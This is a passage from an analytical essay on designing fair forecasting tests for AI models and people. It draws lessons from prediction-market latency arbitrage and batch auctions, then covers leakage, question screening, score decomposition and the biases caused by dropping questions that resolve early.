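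Polymarket had the same problem with contracts on whether the price of bitcoin or another cryptocurrency would rise or fall over 15 minutes. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, bots watched prices on the large crypto exchanges, which moved slightly before Polymarket's own. They bought when the direction was already clear from exchange prices but Polymarket's odds were still near 50/50.

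In January 2026, Polymarket began charging a fee to anyone who accepted an existing offer in these markets, and it pays the money to the people who post offers. Polymarket's *Changelog* (2026) gives the peak rate as 1.56 percent, at a price of 50 cents, which is where the bots had been trading. At that price the fee is about 0.8 cents a share, so a trade expected to gain half a cent before the fee would lose money. A bot that buys at 50 cents using data that show the share is worth 60 cents still makes more than 9 cents. Such a fee therefore discourages trades on small discrepancies but does little to deter someone who already knows the answer.

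By the end of March, Polymarket had extended fees to most of its categories, including politics and weather but not geopolitics. Those later fees look more like ordinary pricing than a response to bots.

Polymarket has also used delays. In an account republished by the crypto exchange MEXC, traders said they noticed in early 2026 that a half-second delay on accepting offers had disappeared without an announcement, but the evidence for this is thin. In June, according to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026), the platform announced that traders could no longer cancel orders in its crypto and finance markets once those orders had entered a 250-millisecond delay.

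Without the ban on cancelling, a bot could offer to buy at 50 cents, watch bitcoin for a quarter of a second, and then let the purchase go ahead if bitcoin rose or cancel it if bitcoin fell. The delay would then give the bot the extra time to see the news that was meant for the market maker. Mavroudis describes a cruder version of this tactic from a US futures exchange. Before an economic announcement, traders sent every piece of an order except the last. If the news was good for them, they sent the final piece, and if it was bad, they deliberately corrupted it so that the exchange would reject the order.

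Polymarket does not trade in batches, although the blockchain that records its trades adds a new block about every two seconds. The platform matches orders before they reach the blockchain, so a faster bot can still beat a slower one to a trade between two blocks. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 600 markets and found no meaningful tendency for quotes to change in step with the blocks.

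### Objections

Batching makes everyone wait, including people who weren't competing on speed. Alqithami (2026), in *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks*, objects that any system that equalises arrival times has to run at the pace of its most distant participant. His alternative, designed for selling network capacity, accepts bids immediately but marks down those from bidders who had more time to spare. In simulations of satellite and internet networks, this removed the advantage of being close and kept more than 99 percent of the best achievable value, but the method depends on a trusted record of everyone's delays. Kuhle would also avoid compulsory waiting, by letting traders choose when each order executes.

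A delay of a tenth of a second makes almost no difference to an investor who plans to hold a share for years. It matters more to a market maker that has to leave its quote unchanged during the delay, because the price may move in the meantime. Adadurov and colleagues measured this risk for automated trading pools on the Ethereum blockchain, which cannot withdraw their quotes between blocks. Using the price of ether on the exchange Binance from June to August 2026, they found that reducing the time between updates from twelve seconds to one cut the expected price move by 84.5 percent.

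If prices followed a standard random walk, the expected move would grow with the square root of time, and the reduction would be 1 − 1/√12, or about 71 percent. The actual reduction is larger because the price did not change at all in most seconds. This is a strong argument against auctions with binding quotes, but a much weaker one against the auctions that Budish and his co-authors propose, in which a market maker can revise its quote until the interval closes.

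A second complaint is that traders will rush to submit just before the close. Mavroudis expects this, and also expects some traders to ask for more shares than they want in case the exchange has to ration them. The rush is real, but waiting until the last moment gains a trader only the news that arrives in the final d before the close. The d/L calculation already covers that advantage.

Trading near the close becomes much more attractive when traders can influence the result. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports unusual trading around the time Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts settle. People who hold these contracts can also buy or sell bitcoin to push its price past the level that decides the outcome. The unusual trading largely disappeared in 15-minute contracts. The researchers also suggest settling contracts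 on an average price over time, which is harder to move than the price at one instant.

Economists disagree about how trading speed affects research, but speed can reduce the reward for it. In the model Baldauf and Mollner explain in VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps*, an investor who has learned something sends orders to several exchanges, and the orders arrive at slightly different times. Fast traders see the first purchase, guess the reason and change their prices on the other exchanges before the remaining orders arrive, so they take part of the profit from the investor's research.

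A delay on one side of the market can make this worse, because it gives market makers even longer to withdraw their quotes after seeing that first purchase. If every exchange used sealed batches that closed at the same moment, the purchase would stay hidden until all the orders had executed. Indriawan and his co-authors found no clear change in how well prices reflected information after Taiwan stopped using batch auctions. Some measures improved and others got worse, which gives little support to the fear that batching makes prices less informative.

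Delays might also fail to reduce spending on speed. In *A Model of Strategic High-Frequency Trading and For-Profit Exchanges with Intentional Delays*, Aoyagi (2021) shows that demand for fast connections can rise as exchanges lengthen their delays. This result comes from a model in which the same firms both quote and snipe, so it describes what could happen and does not contradict the improvement on Eurex. But it means that narrower spreads alone do not prove that the arms race has slowed.

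### What carries over to forecasting tests

A shared deadline works for forecasts roughly as the end of a batch works for orders. Suppose a test accepts forecasts for two weeks, and one model needs five minutes to search and answer while another needs an hour. If both start as late as they can, the faster model can use 55 minutes of news that the slower one misses. Two weeks contain 20,160 minutes, so if news arrives at random, the faster model's lead matters for about 0.3 percent of it (55/20,160), which an organiser can safely ignore.

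The calculation assumes that news is equally likely at any moment, but official statistics come out at scheduled times. If the inflation figure comes out at 8:30 and the deadline is 9:00 that morning, the slower model has to start at 8:00 and will miss the figure, while the faster model can start at 8:55 and read it. Moving the deadline to the evening gives both models time to find the figure, which makes the contest fair but leaves nothing to predict.

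In a market, traders who all know the new value bid against one another until the profit is gone. Competition doesn't shrink the gain in a forecasting test, because a model's Brier score doesn't depend on how many other models have the same information. In the earlier example, looking up five answers in a hundred improved the score by about 0.011, and every model that finds those answers gets the full improvement.

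The effect on the results depends on who is being compared. If all the models find the same five answers, their ranking hardly changes. But human forecasters who answered before the release fall behind by the full score the models gained from those answers, though they may have judged the evidence just as well.

An organiser could imitate price competition by scoring each forecast against the average of the others made at the same time. Models that had all read the figure would then gain no advantage over one another from it. But a model that found it when the others did not would still get a large reward, and the organiser could not tell from the score whether that model had reasoned better or found the right page.

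The reference forecast may not be part of the batch. A market maker can cancel an outdated quote, but a freeze value does not change after the organiser records it. Forecasts from people who must submit early and cannot revise them are also fixed, like the binding quotes of the Ethereum pools.

For questions with a scheduled answer, Kalshi's inflation contract is a better guide than any batch auction. Trading stops before the inflation figure is published, so even the fastest trader can't act on it.

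## Deciding whether the score should reward finding data

Closing a test before an official release keeps the published answer out of it, but models can still find a lot of other information before then. Suppose three models forecast the May inflation figure on 5 June, all before the deadline. The first uses only articles that the organiser supplies. The second searches the web and finds a page of supermarket prices that the others missed. The third belongs to a company that pays for a private feed of card transactions. Whether the web page and the private feed count as unfair advantages depends on what the organiser wants the score to measure.

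### Three things a score can measure

A fixed-evidence test gives every model the same documents and no way to look for more. Researchers need it when they want to know how well a model reasons, or whether a change in training improved its judgement. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using questions that had already resolved. To forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026, each model read summaries of ten news articles from the two weeks before 3 December 2025. The test measures how well a model weighs those articles, so any other information about the event counts as leakage. The weakness of this design is that whoever selects the documents has already done the research, so a model can't show that it would have found an important document they missed.

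A common-cutoff test lets each model search for itself, but only for information available up to a shared cutoff time. It suits an organiser who wants to rank models or compare them with people. Choosing good queries, finding an obscure page and reading it correctly all count as skill. Information from after the cutoff is leakage, and so is data that only one entrant can get.

A deployed-system test scores a forecasting service as a customer would receive it. An investor or government office choosing between services needs this kind of test. A private transaction feed counts as a legitimate strength here because the customer benefits from it. An answer that is already public still shouldn't earn points, since the customer could look it up. The score measures the whole service, so it is only weak evidence about the language model inside it.

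| Target | Who needs it | What counts as skill | What counts as leakage | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evidence | Researchers studying how models reason | Weighing the documents supplied | Any other information about the event | Same documents for everyone, no search |
| Common cutoff | Organisers ranking models or comparing them with people | Finding and reading evidence from before the cutoff | Later information, data only one entrant can get | Same cutoff and search access, saved search records |
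| Deployed system | People choosing a forecasting service | Using any source the service will have in real use | Answers already public, access that exists only in the test | Same forecast deadline, unpublished answers, disclosed data sources |

Metaculus, a platform where people and AI systems forecast, runs two comparisons on largely the same questions. In spring 2026 it ranked 65 of its own bots, which used different models but the same prompt. The top twelve all used the same news service, so the ranking mostly reflects the models. The other comparison, an open tournament, let outside developers enter bots with their own research methods. Only one of Metaculus's own bots reached the top 20 in that tournament, and none reached the top ten.

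According to its developer, the winning bot runs several research services at once and takes screenshots of the pages that will settle each question. Reading such a page is good research until the answer is published there, after which the bot is just looking it up. Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' predictions from the bots because copying them would have ruined the comparison with people.

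### Is searching part of forecasting?

People use forecasts to make decisions, and a forecast based on a page nobody else found is just as useful for that. Human forecasters also spend much of their time looking for evidence, so a test that bans search leaves out a large part of forecasting.

Testing models without search leaves out a large part of their performance. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on resolved questions, using an archive that hides every article published after a chosen date. Without search, the models chose the right answer 58.7 percent of the time. When they could search articles published up to the midpoint of each question's forecasting period, that rose to 68.8 percent.

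Using later evidence raised accuracy by about ten points, roughly as much as searching at all did. Chi and colleagues also tested a version that had to map the causes of each event. It scored 64.4 percent with evidence up to the midpoint and 74.7 percent with evidence up to one day before resolution. When the models could search the live web after the events, accuracy rose to 88.8 percent. An organiser can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model is ahead because it searched or because it searched later.

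Competition results are often cited as evidence that research helps. In *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, grace_mclain (2026) reports that 39 developers, 29 of them prize winners, answered questions about their bots after the autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament. Bots with more research sources tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. Prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources, and the others used 1.00.

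A correlation of 0.42 means that the number of sources accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in scores, and developers who connect several sources may well put more work into everything else. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* finds a weaker correlation among 42 bots in the later spring 2026 tournament, 0.19, which could easily be chance. Scraping web pages (0.33) and checking similar questions or markets (0.34) had stronger links with the score, but neither was significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. None of those features recorded when a bot searched, so even a firm correlation would not show whether better research or fresher data had raised the scores.

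The main argument against rewarding search is that a score earned by looking things up does little to measure how well a model forecasts when nothing has been published on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that ForecastBench's data-series questions may favour AI because they involve looking up lots of data and working out base rates. The benchmark's market questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

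Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the point more forcefully. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer. It says its clients mostly ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are thin, and that some market questions, such as the price of a commodity on a given date, are really data questions too. In April 2026 it could still point to a clear human lead on market questions. By July an AI system ranked above the superforecasters there too, which weakens any claim that AI can only look things up. Still, success on questions with plenty of data does not establish success on questions with little, so an organiser should report the two separately.

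Customers have reason to care about copying even if they don't care where accuracy comes from. Good Judgment cites ForecastBench's finding that GPT-4.5, when its prompt included market forecasts, submitted exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions. A system that copies market forecasts can score well while giving customers only information they could get for free on the market's website.

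For a live test of models that search, the common cutoff is usually the best choice. Banning search would exclude much of what these systems are built to do from the test. If entrants could use any data from any time, the organiser would have no way to explain why the winner won.

### Milkyway and the value of coming back to a question

*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents Milkyway, a forecasting system that makes it harder to separate research from timing. Milkyway returns to each question several times before the question resolves, and only its last forecast counts. After every attempt, it writes a note of its forecast, reasons, sources and uncertainties. From the second attempt on, it compares the notes and edits a short list of instructions for next time, covering which factors to follow, how to find and check evidence,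 and when to keep a forecast uncertain. The list cannot include predicted answers or raw evidence.

Wei and colleagues compared Milkyway with an otherwise identical version that kept no instructions. Both answered the same questions daily, from four days before resolution to one day before. On a 100-point scale, Milkyway gained 13.0 to 16.9 points over that period, and the other version gained 0.9 to 7.8.

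Those gains exaggerate the method's benefit because Milkyway happened to score 1.0 to 5.6 points lower than the other version on the first day, when its list was still empty and the two worked the same way. Its final-day lead of 5.5 to 8.3 points is a safer estimate, though it comes from sets of only 28 or 35 questions.

The researchers also ran four rounds on a single day to remove the effect of newer evidence. Milkyway improved by 5.7 points from the first round to the last, while the version without memory lost 1.5. But the score of the version without memory ranged from 32.5 to 54.4 across otherwise identical runs, so Milkyway's gain could be luck.

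One question asked about migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the correct figure was 4.48. Milkyway first predicted 35.20 because it had read the wrong statistic. Its prediction fell to 5.46 on the second day, before its list had any entries. It then kept using the instructions to find the right page of a live migration tracker, and its final prediction was 5.24. The version without memory was still reading the wrong statistic on the last day, when it predicted 27.18.

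In a common-cutoff test, finding that page and returning to it is good research, as long as every rival can also search until the last day. If the rivals had to answer three days earlier, Milkyway would get credit for newer data as well as for its method. An organiser who allows revisits should allow them for everyone and compare forecasts made on the same day.

### Splitting accuracy into bias, information and noise

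*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents the BIN model, a statistical model that divides differences in accuracy into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the extent to which forecasts vary with the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome.

Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The table extends their example with expected Brier scores and a forecaster who sees both tosses. Information here is the covariance between forecast and outcome, and noise is the forecasts' variance minus that covariance.

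| What the forecaster sees or believes | Forecast | Bias | Information | Noise | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no tosses | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Sees no tosses, thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | 0.36 | +0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.1996 |
| Sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss and mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
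| Sees both tosses | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 |

For real events, the model replaces the coins with a hidden variable Z*, the sum of all past and future signals that bear on the event. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's interpretation of the signals is another variable, Z. Both follow a normal distribution, Z* has a variance of 1, and

bias μ = E[Z] − E[Z*]

information γ = Cov(Z, Z*)

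noise δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Nobody can observe Z or Z*, so the method estimates the three quantities from two groups' forecasts on many questions. It then replaces one group's values with the other's, one at a time, and calculates how much each replacement changes the expected Brier score. The order affects these changes, so the method averages them over all six orders.

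Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thirty days before resolution, teams of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for ordinary teams with training. In the model, less noise accounts for a 16.9 percent improvement on the ordinary teams' score, less bias for 10.0 percent and more information for 6.4 percent. The superforecasters' advantage apparently came more from consistency than from unusual insight into the news.

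Besides normal distributions, the split assumes that the forecasters in a group are interchangeable and that the questions are independent, with the same expected bias, information and noise on each. It also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them and the method could no longer separate the parts. The estimates held up reasonably well in simulations that relaxed normality and independence, but the researchers still warn that economic forecasts may depend too heavily on one another. The same concern applies to any test with many questions from related data series. Lookups cause a further problem. If an AI model can look up 5 answers in 100 and has to reason about the rest, it has no single level of information, so the estimate blends two very different situations.

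Even a perfect estimate of the information term would not separate timing from insight, because the term measures only how closely forecasts follow the outcome. In the coin game, seeing the second toss as well as the first triples information from 0.0625 to 0.1875 without any better reasoning. On a real question, a model can raise its information by noticing what an old report implies or by searching after a new figure appears. Copying a market price probably raises it too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that prediction markets improve accuracy partly by extracting more information, and a copied price contains that information.

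Comparing everyone's forecasts thirty days before resolution only partly solves this. In the tournament data, a forecast stood until its author changed it, so some of the forecasts in that comparison could have been weeks old. The forecasts of a person who read the news daily would reflect more information than those of an equally perceptive person who had not checked for a month.

The information term is easier to interpret when all the models have the same documents. Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of one model, each with a different scoring rule as its reward. Two versions had almost equal Brier scores on 965 questions, 0.1648 and 0.1653, but by the BIN model's estimates, one had more information and the other had less noise. Both received the same summaries, so the difference in information cannot come from search or newer data. The BIN components are estimates, and their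 sum differed from the observed improvement by one to two percent of the original model's score.

An organiser of a live test can run each model twice on the same day, once with its own search and once with a folder of documents shared by all the models. Differences between the models' scores on the shared folder mostly reflect reasoning, and the change in a model's score when it does its own search shows what its research adds. ForecastGym instead separates information that a model missed from information that it misread.

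## Choosing questions whose answers are not yet out

The organiser has to choose questions whose answers nobody can look up before the forecast deadline, because giving every model the same documents does not help if one of them contains the answer. How hard it is to find such questions depends mainly on how precisely the organiser knows when each outcome will become final.

### The 2026 World Cup as an easy case

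Football matches start at a set time, and nobody can publish a result before then. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI assistants with web search to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, each about 24 hours before kickoff. The assistants could not have looked up the results, and it would not matter if some forecasts came an hour or two late.

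The organiser still has to define the result. Ding and colleagues used the score after 90 minutes, so they counted a knockout match that went to penalties as a draw, and its determination time came before the shootout. A question about which team goes through would have a later determination time.

Each forecast's score was the sum of its squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so a forecast of one third for each would score 0.667. The betting market scored 0.469 and the assistants between 0.471 and 0.483. All four picked the same most likely outcome in 92 percent of matches, which makes them hard to tell apart.

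The schedule kept the assistants from looking up results, but they could still copy the bookmakers' odds. One assistant cited the odds in every forecast and another in only 12 percent, yet the probabilities from all four correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. The comparison with the market is also imprecise, because the knockout odds are opening odds, which bookmakers may have set before the assistants searched. The assistants could therefore have had newer information than the market they failed to beat, although a gap of 0.002 over 104 matches is too small to mean much.

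### Screening a question

Most questions have no kickoff. An organiser can screen them in five steps.

1. Estimate the earliest determination time and the earliest publication time, not just the scheduled ones.
2. List every source that could give the answer away before the official announcement, such as provisional figures, public dashboards, court records and local newspapers.
3. Reword or reject the question if any of these could settle it before the forecast deadline.
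4. Search for the answer just before releasing the questions.
5. Search again at the deadline and save the results.

Questions' resolution dates are often wrong. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which builds questions from news articles, reports that on average only about 70 percent of its questions had a resolution date within a month of the date found by a model with search. Its final manual check also rejects any question about something already settled or widely known.

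Time zones cause smaller errors. Metaculus reads a date as UTC unless the question says otherwise, while *Futurex Online*, a set of live questions for AI models, gives times in GMT+8. One of its questions, about which regions of England will show high mortality, resolves at 23:59 on 20 August, which is 16:59 in England, seven hours before the day ends there.

A news search can also miss an answer that is already public. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 1,499 questions and later resolved them. One question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list by the end of 2025. The only reliable check was the list itself, but the agents running on Gemini 3 Pro got the answer wrong because they took a lack of reports of new names to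 mean that there were none.

Bosse and colleagues found that most AI agents also struggle with search forms, with pages that load their content after a click, and with figures buried in long PDFs. Official data often appear in these places, so a person should check there. Otherwise an entrant with a better browsing tool could read an answer that the screener missed. Using several search services also helps, since four in five of the page addresses that Tao and colleagues collected came from only one of the four services they used.

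### Events that could happen on any day

Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, but the event may already have happened when the question opens, without the author knowing. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so, and Metaculus had to resolve the question as ambiguous.

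The event can also happen after a question is written but before the models forecast it. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions by 2 October 2025 and gave many of them a window from 15 October to 31 December, but their agents did not start researching until 21 October. One question asked whether the US government would shut down for at least five consecutive days during that window. A shutdown had begun on 1 October and was still going on, so the answer was already yes by 21 October.

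A delay of a few days can also distort a comparison. A model's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when Bosse and colleagues had it research several sub-questions first. But they ran this extra research two days after the original research, when the windows were already open, so newer information may explain part of the gain.

On ForecastBench (2025), events can happen in the ten days between the creation of a question set and its due date. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance of happening within 40 days of the question's creation, at a constant rate. The chance that it happens in the first ten days is

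1 − 0.8^(10/40) = 5.4%

so about one such question in 18 would have its answer before any model sees it. A search on the due date is needed to catch these.

Near the end of the window, "no" becomes the likely answer if the event has not yet happened. With two days left, the chance of the same event has fallen from 20 percent to 1.1 percent. In 2022, a participant in a forecasting competition for AI models complained that many questions became a "historical fact lookup" a day or two before closing. *The Autocast Competition* (Autocast, 2022) replied that the closing date gave some information but did not decide most questions. That is fair for a vote on the last day, but not for an event that could have happened at any time in the preceding months.

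The simplest remedy is to ask about a period that starts after the forecast deadline and ends well after it. With a deadline of 20 October, the question would cover 21 October to 31 December. If an event can happen only once, such as a law passing, the organiser still has to check that it has not already happened, because that would make the answer a certain "no".

### Periods that have ended

Company results and official statistics usually describe a period that is already over, as in the May inflation example. One question in *Futurex Online* asks for the exact revenue that the chip maker Analog Devices will report for a fiscal quarter. Such a question is fair if the deadline comes before both the release and any early announcement of the results.

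The rules should also specify which version of a figure counts. Karger and colleagues resolve ForecastBench's data-series questions using the latest available data, which can change after the first release. The first release may therefore nearly settle a question without being the final answer. The organiser should count the answer as published at the first release unless revisions are usually large enough to change the outcome.

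### Averages and running totals

An average or total can be largely known before the period it covers is over. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises ForecastBench questions such as "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" By 25 July, anyone can look up most of the month's temperatures.

Take a 30-day month in which the daily temperatures are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ. Before the month starts, the standard deviation of its average is σ/√30. After k days, only the remaining 30 − k are uncertain, and the standard deviation of the average is

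σ√(30 − k)/30

Dividing this by the original gives √((30 − k)/30).

| Days observed | Remaining standard deviation, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| 5 | 91% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 24 | 45% |
| 29 | 18% |

After 24 days, 80 percent of the data are available, but 45 percent of the original standard deviation remains. The question is still open, but having the data gives a forecaster a large advantage.

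Suppose the standard deviation of daily temperatures, σ, is 2°C, the expected average for a 30-day month is 20.0°C, and the question is whether the actual average will exceed 20.3°C. Before the month starts, the probability is about 21 percent. If the first 24 days average 20.5°C and the other six are still expected to average 20.0°C, the projected average is 20.4°C and the probability rises to about 73 percent. A forecaster who answers then has an expected Brier score on this question that is better by (0.73 − 0.21)², or about 0.27, just from having the first 24 days' temperatures.

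Real temperatures are not independent. Warm days tend to follow warm days, so the observed days help predict the days to come. If each day's departure from normal has a correlation of 0.7 with the previous day's, and that correlation fades steadily as in the standard model, the remaining standard deviation after 24 days is about 32 percent of the original.

Using partial data is good research when every forecaster can get data for the same days. If some forecasters answered earlier, or the organiser wants to test longer-range judgement, the deadline should come near the start of the period the question covers.

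Questions about running totals need two checks. The first is whether the total has already reached the threshold, which settles the question if the total can never fall. For example, Bosse and colleagues asked whether the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season would have at least 15 named storms, and the answer would be yes as soon as the fifteenth storm was named. The second is whether the total can still reach the threshold in the time left. If a racing team needs more points than the remaining races offer, the answer is already no.

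Tao and colleagues describe a question that official limits had almost settled in advance. It asked whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a week, when caps allowed at most 226, so the answer could be yes only if the canal ran at its limit. All four models had read about the caps, yet three gave probabilities between 0.43 and 0.60, while the market probability was 0.06. Nobody had published the outcome, so the question was a reasonable test of reading and arithmetic. If the cap had been 225, the answer would have been certain to be no, so a screener should calculate such limits before accepting a question.

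Platforms that score forecasts continuously can leave questions about totals open longer. In guidance it has since replaced, Metaculus suggested closing questions about totals such as case counts two thirds of the way to resolution or later, even though the outcome becomes steadily clearer. That suits forecasters who can keep updating, but in a test that takes one forecast from each model, it rewards the model that answers last.

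### Results that some people know first

Some answers are known in one town or industry before the international press reports them. For example, Bosse and colleagues asked whether at least eight new F-16 fighter jets would arrive in Bulgaria by the end of 2025. People near the air base might see the jets land days before any report in English, so a screener should search in Bulgarian and check the defence ministry's site.

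For elections, the deadline should come before polls close and before anyone publishes exit polls or partial counts. It should also be set in local time, because midnight UTC at the start of polling day is the evening before in the United States but around midday on polling day in New Zealand.

Sometimes the early information never appears in ordinary search results. Tao and colleagues describe a question about an album's first-week sales. Every search service returned projections of 46,000 units or fewer, but the market price implied a 0.99 chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Traders were probably following sales or streaming data that the search services did not index. An organiser who relied on search alone would have considered the question open, although the price showed that some people already had a good idea of the answer.

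### Filtering by price

To screen questions for ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues drop any market priced below 10 percent or above 90 percent and any that closes within 48 hours. A language model then removes questions with vague rules or hard-to-verify outcomes. Of 6,754 candidates, 279 were eligible, and the researchers chose 150 of those, at most one per real-world event. They stop collecting search results at the forecast deadline, the start of the event or settlement, whichever comes first.

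Even with these precautions, the AI judge in their leakage check flagged six of the 60 sampled questions (10 percent), and some of those were false alarms. Because the sample is small, the share it would flag across all the questions could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent.

One reason for the remaining cases is that the price filter applies when a question enters the set, while the sampled results come from each question's last collection before its cutoff, which can be many days later. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes a test called Polymarket-Sim that checks later, excluding from the final scoring any event whose probability had already converged by the submission deadline.

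A price check at the deadline catches more published answers, but not those that traders have missed. In ForecastGym, one question was whether a title's Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, would be above 90. Scores above 90 appeared the day after release and the models' forecasts rose sharply, but the market stayed below 50 percent, and the answer was yes. The price check would have kept this question even though the running score strongly pointed to the answer.

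Price filters also remove some good questions, because a heavy favourite can trade at 95 percent before anyone knows the result. A test limited to prices between 10 and 90 percent shows little about whether a model can tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent one, which matters a great deal for rare disasters. Bosse and colleagues planned to drop only questions to which a simple AI forecaster gave less than 2 percent or more than 98 percent, but there were so few that they kept them. The best response to a lopsided price is to search harder for the answer and exclude the question only if the search finds it.

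### Dropping questions that resolve early

Removing a question because its event has already happened seems harmless, but it can bias the scores. Take 1,000 questions about separate events, each with the same 20 percent chance of happening within 40 days at a constant rate. On average, 54 of the events happen in the first ten days, 146 in the next thirty, and 800 not at all. If the organiser drops the 54, the share of "yes" among the remaining questions falls to

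146/946 = 15.4%

This is a mistake for forecasts made on day 0, because it makes an honest forecast of 20 percent look too high. A model that says 15.4 percent gets a slightly better Brier score, 0.130 compared with 0.132. But 15.4 percent is the right answer for forecasts made on day 10, because it is the chance that an event that has not happened by then will happen in the remaining thirty days.

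| What the organiser does with the 54 questions | Forecasts made on day 0 | Forecasts made on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | Fair, with 20% "yes" | A model that searches can look up 54 answers |
| Drops them | Biased, because honest forecasts look too high | Fair, with 15.4% "yes" among the rest |
| Scores them separately | Misleading, because every answer in the group is "yes" | The main score is fair, and the second shows which models found the answers |

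An organiser should therefore drop a question from the main score only if its answer was public by the forecast deadline, and should then drop it for every entrant. The question stays if the event happens a day after the deadline, or if it happened before the deadline but nobody had reported it yet. Scoring the dropped questions separately takes little effort and shows how much a model would have gained from lookups. This separate score is no use for day-0 forecasts, because a model that always says "yes" would score best on the questions that resolved early. For a similar reason, *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against sorting questions by how long the event actually took.

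A price check at the deadline can cause the same bias. If a test drops markets that have converged by day 10 but scores forecasts made on day 0, it removes many of the early events and leaves too few "yes" answers.

Publishing a ranking too soon creates the opposite bias. After ten days, the only resolved questions in the example are the 54 whose events happened, so every honest forecast of 20 percent looks far too low. In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew each one's exact probability. The forecaster seemed to underestimate the probabilities in every sample taken before all the scheduled dates had passed.

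Lehmann also checked 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had scheduled dates still in the future, such as one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of "yes" for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. His remedy is to leave out every question whose scheduled date has not passed, even if its answer is known.

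The same selection can reveal answers in a retrospective test, as in the Queen Elizabeth example. Paleka and colleagues estimate that this affected at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset and at least 10 percent in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the evaluation.

Moving the forecasting deadline earlier after the fact is safe in some cases. Metaculus allows it only when nobody knew the timing of the event in advance and the outcome does not depend on the timing. If a committee announces a prize winner on an unexpected day, a test can discard the forecasts made after the announcement, because the date does not affect who won. For a question about whether something will happen by December, the timing is part of the outcome, so moving the deadline would distort the scores.

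Early resolution can also reward dishonest forecasts. Some platforms have weighted a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the time a question was open in which they took part. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of a question that is due to run for 100 days but resolves after ten. Someone who forecast only on those ten days gets full weight, compared with 10 percent if the question had run all 100 days. An early "yes" therefore counts ten times as much as a "no" after 100 days, so forecasters benefit from starting with a higher probability than they believe.

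Lehmann prefers to ask for a separate probability for each part of the window. In the example, a well-calibrated model would give each event a 5.4 percent chance of happening in the first ten days, and another probability for each later period. The organiser could then score the ten-day forecasts for all 1,000 questions on day 10, without waiting until day 40 or dropping any questions.

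## Setting one deadline and sealing the forecasts

Even when nobody has published the answer to a question, a forecaster who responds on the last day has more information than one who responded a week earlier. An organiser can reduce this advantage by running each question like a batch auction. The organiser releases the question to everyone at the same time, sets one deadline for all forecasts, and keeps them hidden until the deadline passes. The organiser also logs when each search and forecast ran.

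In a batch auction, a longer interval makes a fixed head start matter less, because traders can revise their orders until the close. A longer forecasting window has a different effect because many forecasters answer only once, so they can submit their answers further apart.

### What a difference in timing is worth

Suppose that decisive news reaches 2 percent of the open questions each day. The share it reaches within t days is

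1 − 0.98^t

The table shows the effect on two forecasters who answer at different times. Its last column reuses the earlier example, in which a well-calibrated forecast of 0.65 has an expected Brier score of 0.2275. The later forecaster reads the news and scores almost zero on the affected questions.

| Time between the two forecasts | Questions that news settles in between | Later forecaster's gain in average Brier score |
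|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.014% | 0.00003 |
| 1 hour | 0.08% | 0.0002 |
| 1 day | 2% | 0.005 |
| 3 days | 6% | 0.013 |
| 7 days | 13% | 0.030 |
| 10 days | 18% | 0.042 |

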